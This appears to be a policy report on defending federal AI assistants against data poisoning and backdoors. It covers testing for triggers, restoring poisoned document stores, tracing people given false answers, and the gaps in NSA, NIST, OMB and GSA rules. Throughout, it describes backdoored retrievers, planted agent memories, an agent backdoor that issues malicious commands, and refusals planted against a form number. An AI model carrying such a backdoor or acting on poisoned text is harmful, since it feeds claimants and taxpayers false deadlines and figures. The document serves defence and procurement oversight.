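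An agency can also test the finished model, especially for triggers it can list. A benefits office with 2,000 form numbers could insert each one into five ordinary questions and check whether the answers change. Software can ask all 10,000 questions automatically. This test would probably find the obsolete form number, even if nobody thought to include it in the normal tests.

The same approach is impractical for an arbitrary phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³, or about 125 trillion, three-word sequences. Near misses might narrow the search, but Souly's fine-tuned model mostly ignored words that resembled its trigger, so most close guesses would look like failures.

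The backdoor that Hu, Hu and colleagues planted in an agent should be easier to find, because it also responded to file paths that were not in the poisoned data. A tester who tried enough ordinary paths might set it off without knowing any of the original ones. The tester would need to repeat each test many times, since the agent didn't always issue the malicious command when the trigger was present.

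Asking a model about its preferences can reveal some poison without a trigger search, but it also raises false alarms. At the 30 per cent false-alarm rate in Draganov's test, an agency that tested ten models, one of them slanted, could expect to flag about three of the nine clean ones. A flag would be a reason to investigate a model further, but not to reject it.

A scanner with access to a model's weights can look for unusual internal activity as well as strange answers. RevPRAG, which Mohanty and colleagues describe, checks that activity for signs that the model is answering from poisoned retrieved text. They note that its evaluation didn't include an attacker who adapts to it. RevPRAG also examines individual answers, so a clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared. An agency that rents its model would have to rely on the vendor to run any scan that needs the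 weights.

### Restoring the documents

Suppose the false deduction went live on 3 February and a complaint exposed it on 17 March. If the IRS kept only the latest copy of each page, staff would have to reconstruct the old text from other sources. A versioned store keeps every earlier copy with the dates it was in use, so staff can compare versions and see what changed.

Restoring the whole store to its 2 February state would remove the false figure, but also six weeks of genuine updates. It is usually better to reverse the one bad edit and then review everything else the same account changed. If the agency can't tell which edits came from an intruder, it could remove every page the account recently edited from search until someone has checked them.

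The software must then replace the page's chunks and embeddings and rebuild anything derived from the page, such as saved answers or a GraphRAG summary. Some AI agents keep a memory of past tasks that affects what they do later. Xu and colleagues list several attacks that plant false records in such memories, and an agent could also save the false deduction there during ordinary work. Restoring the original page would not remove either kind of record.

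Restoring documents doesn't help if the search model itself has a backdoor. Xu and colleagues describe *Backdoored Retrievers*, an attack that plants a backdoor while the search model is being fine-tuned, so that a chosen trigger brings up the attacker's text. The agency would have to replace that model and re-embed every chunk, since embeddings from different models aren't comparable. According to Patil, one embedding takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a million chunks would take about 14 hours, which is inconvenient but much easier than retraining a language model.

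If the agency has fine-tuned a model on saved conversations that repeated the false figure, it also has to retrain from the vendor's original model without those conversations. It can do this only if it knows which answers used the altered page.

### Finding the people who received wrong answers

To find those answers, the agency needs a log of each question, the time, the reply and the exact version of every chunk that the model received. A link to the page isn't enough, because after the repair it will lead to the correct figure. The first list of affected answers is then

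affected = answers for which the retrieved chunks included the altered version

This list will include some harmless answers. For example, the model may have retrieved the altered page for a question about filing dates and never mentioned the deduction. Searching the replies for "$15,500" would narrow the list, but it would miss a reply that used the false figure in a calculation and gave only the tax owed. Staff could rerun each question on the corrected store and compare amounts and deadlines instead of exact wording, since a model may phrase the same answer differently each time.

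The log may still not identify the person who was harmed. When a claims representative uses an assistant, the system records the employee's account, not the claimant affected by the false waiver deadline. To find the claimant, the agency would need a case number with each question, or would have to match the time of the question with the employee's appointments. If a public chatbot doesn't require an account, the agency may have no way to contact anyone and could only publish a correction.

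Keeping this information is risky because the questions may contain details of people's health, income or family, and a long-lived log of them would be worth stealing. An agency could store case numbers separately from the conversations and delete both after a set period, which should be at least as long as it usually takes to discover an error. If the IRS deleted its logs after 30 days, it could not identify anyone who received the false deduction in the first two weeks of February.

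Once the agency has a list, it has to correct the decisions as well as the answers. Someone who claimed too large a deduction may need to file an amended return, and a claimant may need a new chance to apply if staff wrongly told her that the waiver deadline had passed. The claimant is harder to find through ordinary records because she may never have submitted a form.

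## What federal guidance and contracts require

An agency can choose to hash its own memos, compare its own figures and keep old versions, but it needs a rule or a contract to make a supplier do the same. NSA's *AI Data Security*, the most detailed federal document on data poisoning, gives only nonbinding recommendations.

### The 2025 information sheet

NSA published the sheet in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and its foreign partners. It is intended for organizations that already use AI in their daily work, including federal civilian agencies, military contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. In its announcement, NSA (2025) called the sheet especially relevant to people who run Defense Department and national security systems.

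NSA advises using authoritative sources, logging the path data takes through an AI system, and checking hashes whenever storing or moving data. Whoever prepares a dataset, including any examples or human ratings for fine-tuning, should digitally sign the original with a method designed to withstand quantum computers. If a training database fails its certificate check, developers should stop the training run and audit the whole database.

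The sheet is less helpful on retrieval. Its general advice on sources and signatures would suit a knowledge base, but most of its specific threats and remedies concern training data. A benefits office would have to work out for itself that it needs to protect the searchable index as well as the original memos.

### A certificate limited to what the vendor knows

The NSA advises buyers of finished models to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model or dataset is free of "known compromised data". Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a vendor that has never searched its data can honestly sign it.

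Suppose a share p of models are poisoned, and the vendor of a poisoned model has a chance d of finding the poison. If every vendor signs unless it has found something, the chance that a certified model is poisoned is

P(poisoned | signed) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Chance that the vendor finds poison (d) | Poisoned models before certification | Poisoned models among those certified |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 1.9% |
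| 80% | 2% | 0.4% |

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the certificate is worth little unless the buyer knows how thoroughly the vendor searched. The certificate could even discourage searching, because a vendor that finds poisoned data cannot sign until it has dealt with it.

More usefully, NSA also suggests that vendors should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that they work. It acknowledges that filtering web-scale data is still a "best-effort endeavor" and that it has no precise method to prescribe. Test results would at least give the buyer some idea of d, although a filter that catches past attacks may miss new ones.

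A certificate also goes out of date. If researchers discover a poisoned web collection in July, a certificate signed in January doesn't help an agency find out whether its model was trained on that collection. The agency needs a contract term that requires the vendor to check and report back.

### Where the advice needs qualifying

NSA recommends adding clean training data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This advice fits poorly with Souly and colleagues' later finding that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor regardless of how much clean text the tested models were trained on. NSA suggests slightly altering copies of existing examples as one way to get more clean data, but those copies wouldn't contain the attacker's trigger, so they would do little to make the model unlearn it. Clean data may work better against poisoning that gives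 a model's output a general slant, since the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number in Draganov's experiments.

NSA advises trusting a web-crawled item only if it appears on many websites. Mass commenting weakens this test, and the Pravda network shows that one operator can also run many sites. Counting independent sources would be a better test, but software can't easily tell which sources are independent.

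The same rule could remove correct information. If the true deadline for an obscure waiver appears on one agency page and a spammer has posted a false one under 50 blog articles, a filter that counts sites will keep the false deadline and discard the true one.

NSA's advice to treat abrupt change as a likely attack is little help against a backdoor, which may change only a few answers even after someone supplies the trigger. NSA also advises retesting a model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it, which is more useful because nobody has to notice a symptom first. Testers would still have to ask about the form number that triggers the backdoor.

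### What binds an agency

Several other documents do create duties, but few of them were written with poisoned text in mind.

NIST, the federal standards institute, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, from which agencies must choose controls for their systems. Its supply-chain family (SR) includes a control on the provenance of systems, components and "associated data", which an agency could apply to training sets and knowledge bases. However, NIST left this control out of the standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-risk systems, so agencies have to add it themselves. In 2025 NIST also proposed overlays that adapt the catalogue to particular uses of AI, such as generative assistants and agents, but an overlay applies to a system only once the agency adopts it.

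In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memoranda M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. According to GAO, M-25-21 requires an agency to decide whether each use is "high-impact", for example because it could affect people's access to benefits. If it is, the agency must complete an impact assessment before deployment and follow minimum risk-management practices. The agency's chief AI officer can waive particular requirements after a written risk assessment, but the agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary of it.

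An assessment of the benefits assistant would be a good time to check who can edit the waiver memos. But an agency might decide that a policy lookup tool isn't high-impact, because a claims representative makes the decision. That reasoning would be weak if the representative usually repeats the tool's answers.

FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, assesses whether a service is secure. This can reduce the chance that an intruder alters stored documents, but it can't establish whether those documents are true or what the model learned before it was added to the service.

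Congress addressed poisoning more directly in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The act requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, and lists data poisoning among the supply-chain risks to cover. Suppliers have to follow such a framework only when the department puts it into contracts. The department already has binding rules on supply-chain security in general, and *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) requires military contracting officers to use revised versions of them.

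| Instrument | Standing | Training data | Fine-tuning set | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA information sheet | Advice | Yes, in detail | Yes | Only in general terms |
| SP 800-53 provenance control | Binding if the agency selects it | If the agency includes it | If the agency includes it | If the agency includes it |
| OMB M-25-21 | Binding on civilian agencies | Indirectly, through the assessment of high-impact uses | Indirectly | Indirectly |
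| FedRAMP | Required for covered cloud services | No | Protects the stored copy | Protects the stored copy |
| Defence authorisation act | Directs the department to write a framework | Yes, as a supply-chain risk | Depends on the framework | Depends on the framework |
| GSA's AI clause | Binding through GSA contracts | Hardly | If it contains government data | Protects it but doesn't check its accuracy |

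### GSA's contract clause

The newest of these is a GSA contract clause on language models, 552.239-7001. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 and the final text on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its own buying rules that doesn't have to wait for formal rulemaking. GSA acquisition staff must follow such deviations in place of the codified text (GSA, 2026), so the clause is already binding in new GSA solicitations, although GSA may still revise it. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-approved suppliers on 6 November, according to law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

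The clause applies when the government buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of AI. Suppliers must protect government data and keep it separate from other customers' data. They may not use it to train or improve their models unless the contract allows it. Most of these requirements concern data leaving the government's control, whereas poisoning comes from text entering the government's systems.

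One change in the final version requires a contractor to "flow down" the clause, meaning pass its terms on, only to subcontractors that handle government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's head of external affairs, had argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". That principle is sensible for confidentiality, but it leaves out the companies that matter most for poisoning, such as one that assembled a web dataset years ago and has never handled government data.

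Still, parts of the clause would help. The ban on training with government data also stops a false answer in one agency's saved conversations from spreading to a vendor's other customers. Under the final text, the government can run automated tests of a model's truthfulness and suspend its use at any time, without proving that anyone attacked it. According to MeriTalk, a system that searches documents must also provide a summary of the steps it records, including retrieval. This could help staff trace a false waiver deadline, but only if the summary identifies the exact version of the memo, rather than just saying "searched policy manual".

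The June draft had come closer to naming the ways poisoned data can enter a system. It barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, retrieval references or system prompts (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). The final version replaced this with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). The deletion probably matters little for data poisoning, because the draft rule covered only partisan judgments that a contractor embedded on purpose. It would not have covered a false benefits deadline, for example.

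The clause also restricts foreign control of the model, and contractors must disclose whether anyone has modified it at a foreign government's request. That disclosure could expose a compromised supplier. The clause does much less to protect against poisoned web text, because American and foreign companies probably train on many of the same pages, as the *Scam2Prompt* comparison suggested.

### Deadlines that start with discovery

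Contractors have to tell the agency about certain events. The table draws on Will and on Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

| Event | Deadline | Use against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor plans to add or replace a model | 30 days beforehand | Gives the agency time to repeat its tests |
| A material change makes answers less truthful or weakens safeguards | 7 days | Helps if the contractor measures the change |
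| An incident may affect the integrity of government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates | Could cover an intruder's edit to a memo |
| Contractor learns of a material violation of the clause | 72 hours after actual knowledge | Helps if the poisoning also broke a contract term |

The 30-day notice is probably the most useful, because the contractor can't fail to notice the event that triggers it. Asking 10,000 test questions about form numbers would take about 14 hours at five seconds each, so an agency could finish before the new model arrived.

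The 72-hour deadlines have the same weakness as NSA's certificate, since they start only when someone discovers a problem. A contractor that never checks its fine-tuning data has nothing to report. It is also unclear whether an old backdoor counts as an incident. An agency could argue that it does, because the model's answers are government data and the backdoor makes some of them unreliable. Defining such a backdoor as an incident in the contract would be safer.

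### One purchase

Suppose a benefits office orders its waiver assistant through GSA. An integrator wins the order, licenses a commercial model, hires a labelling firm to write 20,000 fine-tuning examples, and loads the office's policy memos into a knowledge base.

| Party | Can check | Can't readily check |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Pretraining sources, filters and weights | Whether the agency's memos are correct |
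| Integrator | Fine-tuning examples, the model's signature, search settings | Pretraining data |
| Agency security officer | Accounts, change logs, hashes, the cloud service's security records | Whether a waiver deadline is correct |
| Programme office | The policy and the assistant's answers | Pretraining data and weights |

If the labelling firm has slipped 200 refusals tied to an obsolete form number into its examples, the integrator is in the best position to find them by searching for phrases that always lead to a refusal. The clause makes the integrator responsible for due diligence on subcontractors that handle government data, and the integrator can use the subcontractors' attestations and existing audit papers to show it has done this. A labelling firm that invents its examples from public rules might not count as one of these subcontractors. Even if it does, an attestation that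 it kept government data safe would not reveal the refusals.

If an employee changes the deadline in a policy memo, the security officer's records will show only an authorised edit. Only the programme office is likely to know that the new deadline is wrong, but its staff may not think it's their job to check the assistant, since they didn't buy it and don't run it. The agency should therefore name someone in that office to approve changes to deadlines and payment amounts before they reach the index.

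Responsibility for a pretraining backdoor is harder to assign. The vendor can examine the data and weights, but may have no duty to the agency beyond what it agreed with the integrator. The integrator is responsible to the agency for a model it can't inspect. Legal 500 notes that integrators may depend on the model provider for the information they must disclose. In practice, the agency's best protection is to limit what the assistant can do and test its answers.

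When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights, embeddings, indexes and backups, unless the government's contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects privacy, but it could also destroy the evidence if someone discovers the planted refusals six months later. Before the deletion, the agency should copy the fine-tuning examples, the tuned model and the records of which documents each answer used, and protect the copies as carefully as the originals.

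### The cost to small suppliers

Every added check costs money, and small firms have fewer sales over which to spread the cost. A hypothetical $50,000 bill for contract review, monitoring and record-keeping would be 20 per cent of a $250,000 order but 0.2 per cent of a $25 million one. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, warned GSA about disproportionate compliance burdens in the June draft.

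A small integrator also has less bargaining power. If it asks a large model vendor for test results, the vendor may refuse and lose little business. Many small firms would rather use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. PSC said that passing contract terms on to the developers of these models was unworkable. The final clause exempts "fully open" models from its foreign-control flowdown, but not models whose developers publish only the weights. This distinction makes some sense for poisoning too, because outsiders can search a fully open model's training data, though they may not have done so.

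GSA reduced the burden in the final version by narrowing the clause's scope, allowing some existing FedRAMP reports to satisfy the incident rules, and capping what a contractor pays for shutting down a system after termination for cause at 25 per cent of the affected order. On a $250,000 order, the cap is still $62,500, which could hurt a small firm whose only mistake was choosing a model it couldn't inspect.

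It would be more efficient for GSA or another central office to test each widely used model once and share the results. Small suppliers could then spend their time on the fine-tuning examples and document pipeline, which they control and which differ between agencies.

### Should vendors have to reveal their training data?

Vendors have a reasonable case for keeping their training data secret, because choosing and filtering text is expensive and a competitor could copy a published list of sources. According to Letson and colleagues, the June draft stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

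A vendor that published its sources and crawl dates would also help attackers, because both attacks that Carlini and colleagues described relied on public address lists or schedules. A benefits office could do little with trillions of words of text in which 250 documents might be poisoned.

These are good arguments against publication, but much weaker ones against confidential questions. When someone discovers a planted sentence, an agency could ask the vendor whether the sentence appears in the training data, how often, and which models trained on it. The vendor would have to search for the sentence and close variants, not just compare page hashes. The vendor could answer without revealing any other source. An independent evaluator could check the search under a confidentiality agreement, so the agency wouldn't have to rely on the vendor's word.

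A contract could require this and set a deadline for the reply. The vendor would need to keep a searchable copy of its training data for as long as agencies use the model. That costs money and may conflict with promises to delete some of the data. If the vendor has already deleted a source, it could at least tell the agency that it no longer knows the answer.
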